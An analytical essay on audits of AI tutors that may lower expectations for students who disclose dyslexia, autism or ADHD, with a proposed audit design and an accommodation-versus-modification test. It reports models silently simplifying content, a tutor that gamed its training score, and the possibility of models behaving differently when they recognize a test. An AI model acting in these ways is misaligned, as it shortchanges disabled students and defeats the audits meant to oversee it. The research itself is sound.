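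Human readers seem to have noticed the difference too. Upadhyay and colleagues asked 100 students and professionals to compare pairs of answers. When participants had to choose which answer gave better access to the subject, they picked the one given without the disclosure 82% of the time.

Disclosures of cognitive conditions, including dyslexia, ADHD and autism, made the tone slightly more patronizing than disclosures of conditions such as blindness or limited use of the hands. The loss of content was about the same for both, with a difference of 0.013 that could be due to chance. The models may simplify whenever a user mentions any disability, which would be hard to defend, since limited use of the hands is no reason to leave equations out of an answer. But the results don't rule out that the index mostly measures chance variation, which would be similar whatever the disability.

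### Forecasts and advice

Levkovich, Rabin and colleagues (2025) looked at forecasts directly in *Attributional patterns toward students with and without learning disabilities*. They had ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini each rate eight descriptions of students ten times, and compared the ratings with those of Australian and Chinese trainee teachers. The students differed in ability and effort, much like the boys in Clark's *Teacher Response to Learning Disability*.

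The models' ratings showed more sympathy and less frustration toward students with learning disabilities than the trainees' did. The models also predicted less future failure than the trainees did, for students with and without learning disabilities. However, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini rated the feedback they would give more negatively than the trainees did.

A model can be more optimistic than a teacher about every student and still expect less of a student with a label. Suppose a teacher rates the risk of failure at 5 for a student without a learning disability and 7 for an equally able student with one, and a model rates them at 3 and 5. The label adds two points in both cases. The paper's abstract compares the models with the teachers but doesn't give each model's own gap between students with and without the label, so the models' optimistic forecasts are not evidence against an expectation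 shift. The models' ratings are also poor evidence about what reaches a student, because they describe the feedback a model would give, and no student would read them.

A model's advice shows more directly what it encourages a person to try. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied the social advice that six models gave to autistic users. They collected 12 stereotypes about autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive or unintelligent, and wrote a dilemma to test each one. The models then produced variations, for a total of 120 dilemmas per stereotype, all in the form "Should I do A or B?"

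Before testing the effect of disclosing autism, Wohn and colleagues checked that their dilemmas could detect the stereotypes. If a model's advice on a dilemma is the same whether users claim poor or good social skills, that dilemma can't show whether the model treats autistic people as socially unskilled. Stating the trait or its opposite changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The researchers then compared the advice given to users who did and did not disclose autism. They collected 345,000 responses in all.

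Disclosing autism had its largest effect on advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 15.5% of the time when users did not disclose autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also steered autistic users toward familiar choices and away from dates and confrontations.

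Advice on the dilemmas about low intelligence barely changed. In the original version, someone has a problem at work that calculus could solve and wonders whether to try it or hand it to a coworker. Wohn and colleagues measured each change as the difference between two rates divided by the larger rate. The change in Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice about invitations was 0.79, while the changes for the low-intelligence dilemmas were 0.06 or less.

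This is the most encouraging result in the audits, because working on a hard problem is the part of the study most like schoolwork. It still calls for caution, because people also stereotype autistic people as geniuses, which might cancel out the opposite stereotype. Dyslexia may not have a flattering stereotype to offset the negative one.

The results on invitations also matter for students. An autistic 14-year-old might ask a tutor whether to try out for the debate team, which would be both an intellectual challenge and a stressful social event. If the tutor advised against it because of the stress, the student would lose practice at arguing, even if the tutor judged the student's ability fairly.

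Wohn and colleagues also showed some of these results to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing or worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. One objected that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". People make much the same complaint about statistical discrimination.

### Newer models

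AI companies have replaced most of the models in these audits, and a shift in GPT-4o's behavior is only weak evidence about its successors. Two of the audits include newer models, but neither covers the leading models of late 2026.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on 66 pairs of questions and disclosures. All the models sometimes gave much less technical answers after a disclosure. But the researchers chose the pairs from those that had caused the largest changes in the open-weight models, so the test can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Of the 30 worst cases, five followed a mention of ADHD and none followed a mention of dyslexia, but the sample is too small to show that dyslexic users are safer.

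In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested GPT-5's chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 24 questions about planning, technical ideas, distress and pressure to act "normal". They put a profile of the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives a model. The four profiles covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and ADHD with autism.

Adding only the profile made the replies about 39 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one) and added between one and two headings on average. When the models also received explicit instructions on how to adapt, the replies were about 84 tokens longer than without any profile. These models therefore wrote more for neurodivergent users, although a longer reply can still require less of the reader. The profiles also listed preferences about format, detail and tone, so the models may have been following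 those preferences instead of reacting to the diagnosis. Gupta and Buryi included no student work.

Gupta and Buryi also had two language models judge whether the replies were infantilizing, and the scores were close to zero. But the judges agreed less often than chance would predict, scoring −0.70 for infantilization on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gupta and Buryi suggest that the low scores count against the idea that models are broadly patronizing toward neurodivergent users, but the judges disagreed too much for the scores to establish that.

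Gupta and Buryi found that words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "might" fell from about two per reply to fewer than 0.5, and they regard this as clearer writing. Tan and colleagues found that "consider" became rarer when the prompt mentioned a learning disability, but they regard hedged suggestions as a way of leaving choices to the writer. Both views could be right. An autistic student might well prefer "answer this objection" to "you might consider whether there are other views". For the 14-year-old, whether the tutor mentions the objection matters more than how gently it does so.

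### Why the label changes the reply

The simplest explanation is that most of these prompts instructed the model to adapt to the student but included little information about that student. The table lists what each kind of prompt contained.

| Task | What the model learned about the person | Did the prompt ask it to adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on school essays | A learning disability, as well as the essay itself | Yes, to the student's needs |
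| Explanations of general topics | One characteristic, such as "neurodivergent" | Yes, to the student's experience and prior knowledge |
| Explanations of college problems | "Disabled", with details such as income and college | Yes, to the student's profile |
| Answers to expert questions | A sentence or an earlier message about a disability | No, though a few earlier messages asked for small steps or easier formats |
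| Social advice | A statement such as "I am autistic" | No |

A model given one word about a student and told to suit that student's prior knowledge has to guess what the student knows, because changing nothing would mean ignoring the instructions. People also rely on a label most when they have nothing else to go on, and models show a similar pattern with low-income students. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), graduation-planning ratings for these students were up to 0.59 lower than those for "a student" when the prompt gave minimal information.

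This account best fits the explanations of general topics. It fits less well with the essay feedback, where the models had a whole piece of writing to judge, and with the last two rows, where the replies changed without any request. Perhaps a disclosure works as an indirect request. People don't usually mention facts they consider irrelevant, so a human tutor who heard "I have dyslexia" would also wonder what the student wanted done about it. That could explain why a reply changes at all, but not why the change tends toward simpler content or staying at home.

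Stereotypes in the training text could explain the direction of the change, since teachers' judgements of labelled students often shift the same way. Wohn and colleagues tested this more directly than the other studies here. For each dilemma, they compared the effect of disclosing autism with the effect of stating the stereotypical trait outright. If stereotypes drive the advice, the two effects should be large in the same dilemmas. The effects correlated fairly well for some stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on social invitations. But the average correlation across all stereotypes ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model, so stereotypes seem to explain only part of the change.

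The essay feedback also differs from how teachers react. According to attribution theory, a teacher who thinks a student isn't trying gets angry. When Tan and colleagues described a student as unmotivated, the models became more enthusiastic. Seven of the 20 words typical of that feedback, including "great", "let's" and "try", are also on the list for learning disabilities. The models became blunter, using more words such as "error" and "unclear", only when the prompt described a student as failing to meet academic standards. If they had simply copied teachers' reactions, they should have been somewhat blunter with the unmotivated student too.

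The enthusiasm may come from a later stage of training, in which people or other models rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce replies that rate well. If raters prefer kind replies when someone mentions a difficulty, the model could learn to comfort that person even when criticism would be more useful. According to research that Taheri and colleagues mention, training that rewards agreement over accuracy causes some of the harm to disabled users. The praise in the essay feedback and the sympathetic ratings of the vignettes fit this explanation. The results from the newer models fit it less well, because the replies to neurodivergent users became less cheerful overall.

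Upadhyay and colleagues suggest two further causes. A model may confuse making a text accessible with simplifying its content, for example by deleting equations instead of formatting them for a screen reader. Its training text may also contain few examples of someone mentioning a disability and then receiving an expert answer. Both are only hypotheses, because Upadhyay and colleagues did not examine the models' training. Gupta and colleagues likewise leave open whether the cause is the training text, the later training or the design of the models.

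Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving the same pairs of requests to an open-weight model before and after it is trained with ratings. The shift more likely comes from the training text if it is already there before this training, and from the ratings if it appears only afterwards.

Instructions can sometimes change how a model treats a diagnosis. When users asked Gupta and Buryi's two models how to act more normal, mentioning autism or ADHD in a profile barely reduced how much the models encouraged them to hide their traits. When the researchers also told the models not to give that advice, scores for it across the whole test fell by 36% for GPT-5's chat model and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A similar instruction would tell a writing tutor to point out every problem in a dyslexic student's argument that it would point out to anyone else.

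## How to measure lowered expectations in a model

A company that tells its tutor to criticize every student's argument equally needs a way to check whether the instruction works. The word counts and one-sided index used in earlier audits aren't quite enough for this. Researchers can improve on them by deciding in advance what to count and how large a difference matters.

### Five versions of one request

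The researchers collect several hundred persuasive letters by real students aged about 14 and send each letter to the tutor in five versions. All five include the question "How can I improve this letter?" and differ only in one added sentence.

| Version | Added sentence | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | None | A second run of the same request | Chance variation |
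| Irrelevant fact | "I have two brothers." | No disclosure | The effect of any personal remark |
| Diagnosis | "I have dyslexia." | No disclosure, then irrelevant fact | The expectation shift, then the part due to the diagnosis |
| Functional need | "Long paragraphs are hard for me to read." | Diagnosis | What naming the condition adds to stating a need |
| Diagnosis and strong ability | "I have dyslexia, and I won my school's debating prize." | Diagnosis | Whether evidence about the student counteracts the label |

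The functional-need comparison is less reliable when the stated need doesn't closely match the diagnosis. Dyslexia affects spelling as well as reading, so a tutor that stops correcting spelling only when given the diagnosis may be responding to a need that the functional-need version left out. Specialist teachers could write several statements that together cover the usual needs.

The last comparison also has a weakness, because a debating prize would raise expectations of any student. If there is money for a sixth version, it should mention the prize but not the diagnosis. Comparing the two prize-winners would show whether the diagnosis still matters when there is good evidence of ability.

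The letters can contain unintended hints about the student. When Tan and colleagues gave models only a student's name, non-white and non-male names increased the wording typical of feedback on learning disabilities, though the effects were small and inconsistent. Researchers should therefore remove names. Misspellings such as "nesesary" are harder to remove, and they may lower a tutor's expectations even when the letter doesn't mention dyslexia. The letters with no disclosure would then already show part of the effect. Researchers could detect this by also sending a copy of every letter with the spelling corrected.

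One sentence can't represent every way of disclosing a diagnosis. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play people with ADHD and described the same symptoms in three formats. For moderate symptoms in a workplace setting, descriptions in words produced stronger ADHD behaviour than ratings on a seven-point scale. An audit of a tutor should use perhaps ten wordings, including "I'm dyslexic" and a parent's "my son has dyslexia", and report the results for each. It should vary the wording of the irrelevant facts and functional needs just as much.

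Each request should start a new conversation with memory off and use the same standing instructions as the real product. Companies update their models often, so researchers also need to record the version and date.

### An outcome for each sign of expectation

| Sign | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks | The difficulty, measured on real students, of the next exercise the tutor sets |
| Standard applied | The grade for the argument of the identical letter, separate from the grade for spelling |
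| Amount and level of criticism | The number of comments on reasoning, and their share of all comments |
| How soon the tutor gives answers away | The number of turns before the tutor writes the missing counterargument |
| Forecasts | The tutor's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the student's chance of doing well in an advanced English class |

Difficulty takes the most work, because an exercise is difficult only in relation to the people who attempt it. Test designers give each question to many students and estimate its difficulty from their answers. In the simplest method, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the gap between a student's ability θ and the task's difficulty β:

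P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A student with ability 0 succeeds half the time at a task of difficulty 0 and 73% of the time at a task of difficulty −1. If the tutor's exercises have an average difficulty of 0 when it doesn't know the diagnosis and −1 when it does, the tutor is setting noticeably easier work.

To apply this to writing, researchers could have several hundred 14-year-olds try a bank of exercises and have teachers judge which attempts succeed. The tutor would then pick the student's next exercise from the bank. It should also write a new one, because Weissburg and colleagues found opposite patterns when GPT-4o chose texts and when it wrote them. Teachers can match the new exercise to the one in the bank closest in difficulty.

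Language models have been poor judges of how difficult an exercise is, although asking one would be cheaper. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of more than 20 models with results from real test-takers in medicine, English and mathematics. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that a model put the questions in exactly the right order. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found that ten models underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The estimates also shifted inconsistently when the prompt mentioned a student's background, so any model that helps rate difficulty must not see the disclosure.

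Having models take the test in place of students doesn't solve the problem. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), simulated test-takers differ from one another less than real students do, which compresses the scale of estimated difficulties. An audit that relied on them would therefore underestimate a drop in difficulty.

The share of comments that address reasoning can mislead on its own. Suppose a tutor makes three comments on reasoning and six on spelling without the diagnosis, then two on reasoning and one on spelling with it. The share on reasoning rises from 33% to 67%, even though the student gets one fewer comment on reasoning. Researchers should report both the number and the share. They should also have teachers identify the most important gap in each letter beforehand, and record whether the tutor mentions it.

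To test how soon the tutor writes the counterargument for the student, a scripted student replies "I'm not sure" at each turn, up to eight times. The measure is the share of conversations in which the tutor has written it by the third turn. An average number of turns would leave out the tutors that never write it. Giving the answer away early is a common failing even when the tutor isn't told of a diagnosis. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, attributes much of it to ordinary helpfulness and pressure to complete the task.

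Researchers should ask for the grade and the forecast in separate copies of the conversation, because asking about an advanced class could affect the comments that follow. It may also be reasonable to set a looser limit for the forecast than for the other outcomes, since a diagnosis can be fair evidence for a prediction.

Researchers need to check that each of the five outcomes can detect lower expectations. Wohn and colleagues did this for social advice by stating the stereotyped trait outright. In a writing audit, researchers could add "I'm in fourth grade" to some requests. If an outcome doesn't change when that sentence is added, then seeing no change when a student mentions dyslexia is only weak evidence that the model's expectations stayed the same.

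### Why readability scores mislead

Several earlier audits used readability formulas, which are free and instant. The most popular, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, uses only two features of a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The tutor's question "What is the best thing the other side could say back?" scores 1.6, suitable for a first or second grader, even though it is the hard question that the 14-year-old's letter needs. "Correct the typographical errors in the introductory paragraph" asks only for proofreading but scores 17.0, the level of a graduate student.

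Readability formulas don't reliably measure how easy a text is to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Six had correlations below 0.3, including Flesch-Kincaid at 0.16, while the best language model reached 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that model-based measures did better than formulas across five other collections of texts, with correlations of up to 0.73. But even a perfect measure of readability would describe only the wording of an exercise, not the thinking it requires.

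*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) shows that simpler sentences don't have to mean less content. The researchers randomly gave 4,563 adults either difficult texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini, then asked everyone the same questions. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. For biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The participants were adults fluent in English, so the size of the benefit may differ for dyslexic teenagers.

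Guidroz and colleagues did this partly by checking for lost content. A model split each original into separate claims, looked for each one in the simplified version and penalized omissions. Auditors could do the same with a tutor's two replies, provided they check each reply for points missing from the other. If each reply contains three points that the other lacks, the diagnosis has changed which points the tutor makes but not how many.

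Raters can measure how demanding an exercise is by recording what the student has to do. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) classifies reading questions by how much of the text a student needs in order to check an answer, and by whether the student can match words or has to infer something. A similar scale for persuasive writing might run from correcting a sentence, through adding an example, to answering an unstated objection.

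### How large a difference matters

Suppose researchers send each of 400 letters twice, once with the diagnosis and once without, and count the comments on reasoning in each reply. On average, the tutor makes 0.30 fewer comments when the letter includes the diagnosis, and the differences between paired replies have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√400 = 0.075, and the 95% interval is −0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.075, or −0.45 to −0.15.

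Before starting, the researchers set a tolerance of 0.10, meaning they would treat a loss of up to one comment in every ten letters as negligible. The whole interval lies beyond that limit, so the tutor fails. A drop of 0.15 would have been less conclusive, because its interval would have run from −0.30 to just below zero. That would be evidence of some loss, but not of a loss greater than the tolerance.

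In the functional-need version, the difference is −0.05, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.10. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a loss of 0.20, twice the tolerance, so they establish neither harm nor safety. Reporting that stating a need has no effect would therefore be a mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based the conclusion on a result that was merely not statistically significant.

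Equivalence testing deals with this by assuming that the difference is too large to ignore unless the data rule that out. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 0.10 or more and the other against a gain of 0.10 or more. If both tests reject, they can treat the two versions as practically equivalent. With the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Researchers concerned only about losses can run just the first test.

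The last two rows of the table suppose that the researchers went on to collect more pairs.

| Version, compared with no disclosure | Pairs | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 400 | −0.30 | −0.45 to −0.15 | −0.42 to −0.18 | Loss beyond the tolerance |
| Functional need | 400 | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 | −0.17 to 0.07 | Undecided |
| Functional need | 4,000 | −0.05 | −0.096 to −0.004 | −0.089 to −0.011 | Some loss, within the tolerance |
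| Irrelevant fact | 4,000 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.05 | No loss found, within the tolerance |

About 4,000 pairs would therefore settle the functional-need question, but only if the estimate stayed at −0.05. Even if that is the true difference, the estimate would vary by chance, and an audit of 4,000 pairs would be inconclusive about a third of the time. The researchers would need about 5,600 pairs for an 80% chance of clearing the tutor.

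With 400 pairs, the two-sided test couldn't have cleared any version. The 90% interval extends 0.12 on either side of the estimate, so it would cross the tolerance even if the estimate were zero. An audit this small can still catch a bad tutor. A useful way to report such results, taken from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an unrelated study of language models, is to give the smallest tolerance the data would have satisfied. For the functional-need version with 400 pairs, that figure is 0.17.

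The choice of tolerance matters as much as the number of letters. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a tolerance use the smallest effect their study can reliably examine. In an audit, this would let larger losses pass when the sample is smaller. With 400 pairs, the tolerance would be about 0.22, so a loss of one comment in every five letters would count as negligible.

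Medical researchers have a better method, which is to base the tolerance on the smallest change patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a tolerance for back pain of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". Auditors could similarly show dyslexic students and specialist teachers pairs of replies with known differences, and set the tolerance at the smallest loss they would object to.

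An average also doesn't show how the lost comments are spread across letters. A drop of 0.30 could mean that three letters in ten lost one comment each, or that one in ten lost all three. The second pattern is worse for the students affected, so the audit should report the whole distribution.

### Who scores the replies

The experiments on diagnostic labels are a good reason to hide the diagnosis from whoever scores the replies. A teacher who knows which student has dyslexia may count a vague remark as a helpful comment on reasoning. Before scoring, researchers should delete phrases such as "since you have dyslexia" and shuffle the replies. At least two people should then classify each comment independently. These scorers may still recognize the condition from the tone, so researchers should also ask them to guess it and report how often they are right.

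Language models can score far more replies than teachers can, but a scoring model may share the tutor's bias. If both favor praise and shorter sentences in feedback for a struggling writer, the scores won't reveal the shift the audit is meant to detect. Using a model from another company helps only if its training didn't produce the same preference. Blinded experts provide an independent check. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 of their generated texts without knowing the condition, and found close agreement with three language models (0.95, with a plausible range of 0.57 to 0.99). The range is wide because only 20 texts were rated, and agreement about ADHD symptoms doesn't guarantee agreement about feedback on arguments.

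Expert raters become more important once a company trains its tutor to do well on the audit. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built an automatic score for how well a tutor adapts its teaching choices to a learner, then trained a model to improve on the weakest cases. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in every activity. A writing tutor could similarly raise its count of reasoning comments by telling every student to "consider the other side", including students whose letters already do.

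### Students who only act out a diagnosis

The single-letter audit uses real students' work, but testing longer conversations requires someone to answer the tutor. Many researchers use a second language model to play the student. If they tell it to play someone with dyslexia, it may write "This is hard, can you make it simpler?" because it associates such requests with the diagnosis. The tutor then simplifies, and the audit records a lowered expectation even though the tutor only did what it was asked.

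Adak and colleagues call this problem profile leakage. They also warn of simulated students who know answers they shouldn't, or who express confusion and then lose it unrealistically quickly. A simulated student without a diagnosis is not necessarily a neutral baseline either. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that models told only "You are a student" scored about the same on an ADHD self-report questionnaire as models playing a student with moderate symptoms (18.2 and 18.0 out of 36), although raters scored their behaviour at 4.4 and 16.6.

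The safest method is to write the student's messages in advance and use the same ones in every version of the conversation, so that only the disclosure of the diagnosis differs. Fixed messages can seem odd when the tutor asks an unexpected question, but neutral replies such as "Can you explain that?" fit most situations. If researchers use a simulated student instead, they should give it specific habits taken from real students' conversations, keep the diagnosis out of its instructions, and insert the disclosure themselves.

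### Later turns and saved memory

Detecting expectation drift requires repeated measurements in one conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured their simulated students after turns 3, 6 and 9. Each time, they gave the questionnaire in a copy of the conversation and continued the original, so the measurement didn't affect later turns. Auditors can use the same method on a tutor by submitting a new letter in a copy at each checkpoint.

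Suppose the tutor makes 3.0 comments on reasoning at the first turn without the diagnosis and 2.7 with it. By the ninth turn, the figures are 2.6 and 1.9. The shift grows from −0.3 to −0.7, so the drift is −0.4. The drop of 0.8 with the diagnosis overstates the drift, since comments also fell by 0.4 without it, perhaps because tutors say less as conversations get longer. Drift is a difference between two differences, so measuring it precisely takes more pairs than measuring a single shift, and twice as many if the two shifts vary independently.

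The fixed script is especially important here because if the simulated student changes during an audit, researchers can't tell whether the tutor has changed too. In free conversation, raters saw the ADHD behaviour of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' simulated high-symptom students decline by 4.0 points out of 36 over nine turns, possibly because the conversations moved on to subjects where the symptoms didn't show. When the other speaker's questions were fixed, it declined by only 0.1. A tutor might also drift in the student's favour, giving the diagnosis less weight as the conversation continues. Adak and colleagues mention language tutors that similarly moved away from the level they had been told to teach at.

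To test the effect of saved memory, researchers can create pairs of new accounts. One user mentions dyslexia in the first session, and the other mentions having two brothers. After several identical sessions on other subjects, both submit the letter without saying anything about themselves. The researchers check what the system has stored, then delete the entry about dyslexia and submit another letter. If the gap between the accounts disappears, the stored entry was probably the cause. If it remains, the assistant may be drawing on the old conversation itself. Repeating the test with a geometry problem would show whether a remark about dyslexia affects subjects where it has little relevance.

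### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when a request looks like an experiment. A pasted essay followed only by "I have dyslexia" resembles the paired tests in published papers, which later models may have been trained on. A tutor could then treat the essay the same with and without the mention of dyslexia during the audit, but still expect less of dyslexic students in ordinary use.

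The best protection against a model recognizing the test is to use real requests. With consent from students and their parents, researchers can take conversations in which a student mentioned dyslexia, remove that sentence, and send the model both versions. They can then compare how much the model's answers shift with how much they shift for artificial requests. A larger shift for the real requests would suggest that the artificial test understates the problem, though the two sets of requests may differ in other ways. If the model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also search it for remarks about being tested, but finding none wouldn't prove that the model hadn't recognized the test.

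### From a difference to a harm

Fewer comments on reasoning can be better, although the tutor in the example failed for making fewer. A teacher might raise only the unanswered objection and leave two minor points for the next draft. The comments the tutor left out might also have been wrong. To tell whether it was right to leave them out, researchers need people who can judge what the student needed.

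Specialist teachers are well placed to judge the content. They read the letter and both replies without knowing which reply followed the disclosure, choose the reply that would improve the letter more, and identify any important comment that is missing. If the shift exceeds the tolerance and the teachers find that the student needed the lost comments, the researchers have good evidence of a lowered expectation. If the teachers prefer the reply that followed the disclosure, the tutor may have adapted well. The teachers can also use the test in "Changing the support without lowering the standard" to judge whether the tutor still holds the student to the same standard in that reply.

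Students with dyslexia, ideally of about the same age, can judge whether they could read the reply, whether they would act on it and whether it felt patronizing. They should see both replies so they can tell what either one leaves out. Researchers shouldn't average the students' judgements with the teachers'. If students like a reply that teachers mark down for omitting the most important criticism, a middling average would hide that the reply was well put but poor in content.

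Teachers' and students' judgements don't measure learning, even when the two groups agree. Only 10 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. An audit can show that a tutor withholds useful criticism from dyslexic students, but measuring how much worse they write as a result requires a trial with real students.

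Dyslexic students will also disagree with one another. If a third of them prefer the shorter reply, that is a reason for the tutor to offer it as an option, but not to give it to everyone who mentions dyslexia.

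## Changing the support without lowering the standard

Specialist teachers comparing a tutor's two replies to the same letter have to decide whether the one that followed "I have dyslexia" supports the student differently or asks less of the student. Special education distinguishes accommodations, which change how a student learns or shows learning without changing the standard, from modifications, which change the standard for what the student has to learn or show.

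According to the Washington State Office of the Education Ombuds' *What are Accommodations and Modifications?*, the main American special education law doesn't define "accommodation" or "modification", though educators broadly agree on what they mean. People often confuse the two. In the IRIS Center training module *What should teachers know about accommodations for students with disabilities?*, the special education professor Margaret McLaughlin gives a pencil grip as an example of a simple accommodation, because the student still has to write the required passages. Letting a student read only simplified stories when the class has to read several kinds of text is a modification. The student may still have to criticise each story and draw inferences from it, so a modification can keep part of the standard.

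Scaffolding helps a student with the skill they are learning, and the teacher withdraws it as the student learns to manage alone. A student with dyslexia may reasonably dictate letters for life, but a tutor that keeps pointing out the other side's best objection should at some point stop and see whether the student can find the objection unaided.

### A test for telling them apart

A change lowers the standard if it removes the need to show the skill the task is for. Otherwise, it changes only the support. The same change can therefore lower the standard in one task but not in another.

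| Change | Accommodation if the task is for | Modification if the task is for |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the text aloud | Knowledge of history | Decoding printed words |
| The student gets extra time | Solving problems | Reading or calculating quickly |
| The student uses a calculator | Choosing the right method | Doing the arithmetic |
| The student dictates | Composing an argument | Handwriting or spelling |

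*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator, makes the same point with the example of a calculator, which nobody should offer in an exam that tests whether students can do the calculations themselves.

A reading comprehension test is a less clear case than the history test or the decoding test. The IRIS Center describes Ahmed, a high school student with an intellectual disability who reads at a second-grade level but understands and remembers what he hears. It counts text-to-speech as an accommodation for him because the aim is comprehension. But according to NAGB, the board that oversees the main national school tests in the United States, research suggests that reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures, so nobody should combine those scores with ordinary ones. The two positions use different definitions of comprehension.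 If it means getting meaning from print, listening leaves out part of the skill. A tutor can avoid choosing between them by having the student read one passage and listen to another, then reporting both results.

The tutor can ignore the spelling in the letter about community service and still pass the test, as long as it is judging how well the letter persuades. If the school also marks spelling, the tutor can't waive that mark, but it can comment on spelling and persuasiveness separately. The principal will also read the letter, and may take it less seriously if it contains "volentere". The tutor could discuss the argument first and suggest a spell-checker at the end, so that the student gets a clean letter without spending the whole lesson on spelling.

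Sentence length needs more care. Tan and colleagues found that "shorter" and "simpler" became more common in feedback when the prompt mentioned a learning disability. Writing the tutor's own comments in short sentences is an accommodation, because the student still has the same argument to fix, but telling the student to write short sentences changes what the student has to produce. Answering an objection often takes a sentence such as "Although some students would find out that they like volunteering, most would do as little as possible." A student who is always told that such sentences are too long gets less practice connecting ideas. The advice is fine when a sentence is confusing, but then any student who wrote that sentence should get it.

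Suppose the tutor lets the student write a persuasive essay in two paragraphs instead of five. The IRIS Center treats a similar cut, from a five-paragraph essay about a planet to one paragraph with three facts, as a modification. Whether the shorter persuasive essay lowers the standard depends on what the class is learning. If the skill is making a claim, supporting it and answering an objection, two paragraphs are enough, and the standard stays the same as long as the tutor still requires all three parts. The standard drops if the class is learning to organize a long argument. Spreading the five paragraphs over five evenings would reduce each evening's work without lowering the standard in either case.

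The same use of AI can pass the test in one subject and fail it in another. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that disabled university students should be able to use AI to put their own thinking into writing. Morgan wants every course team to ask whether a requirement tests knowledge or only the ability to show it in one format, which is close to the test used here. One of Morgan's examples is a dyslexic student who uses AI to organize ideas. That is probably an accommodation in a biology report. In a persuasive letter, organizing the ideas is much of the skill, so a tutor that does it for the student removes part of the task's purpose.

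For a student with a significant intellectual disability, a different standard can be the right choice. American states may set alternate achievement standards for students with the most significant cognitive disabilities. Someone who can't follow a written argument even when a teacher reads it aloud may learn more from giving one good reason for a choice than from failing to write a persuasive essay. But the student may then miss material that later classes and tests require, as McLaughlin warns. The people who know the student should make this decision openly, and a tutor shouldn't make it for them just because it reads the words "intellectual disability". Hearing the grade-level text keeps the standard for Ahmed, while the IRIS Center counts an easier book with fewer facts as a modification.

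Students sometimes ask for easier work. The tutor should first find out what is hard. If the 14-year-old is stuck on four dense pages of sources, software can read them aloud. If the student can't think of an objection, the tutor can give a hint, and if the student is tired, the letter can wait until tomorrow. A student who still wants something easier can have it, since people may decide how to spend their own study time. The tutor should say that the easier exercise leaves out answering an objection, and offer to come back to that part later. If the tutor instead makes the work easier without saying so after learning that the student has dyslexia, the student doesn't get to make that choice.

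All of these answers depend on somebody naming the skill, which students who paste in a letter often don't do. When the assignment is unclear, a tutor can ask what the teacher will be marking. That question is useful for every student, and the answer will usually affect the feedback more than a diagnosis should.

### Help that ends

Scaffolding helps with the skill the task is meant to teach, so it would fail the accommodation test if it were permanent. Suppose the 14-year-old has never answered an objection in writing. The tutor could first show how someone else does it, in a letter about school uniforms. Next it could ask, "What would a student who ended up enjoying volunteering say to you?" On the student's next letter, it could ask only whether anything is missing, and on the one after that, it would say nothing until the student had finished.

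If the tutor instead asks the detailed question about every letter, the student learns to answer objections that somebody else has found and never has to meet the standard, even though nobody decided to lower it. Memory makes this more likely, because an entry such as "needs hints about counterarguments because of dyslexia" could lead the tutor to keep giving hints long after the student has stopped needing them. The tutor could give such entries an end date, or test them now and then by leaving the hint out.

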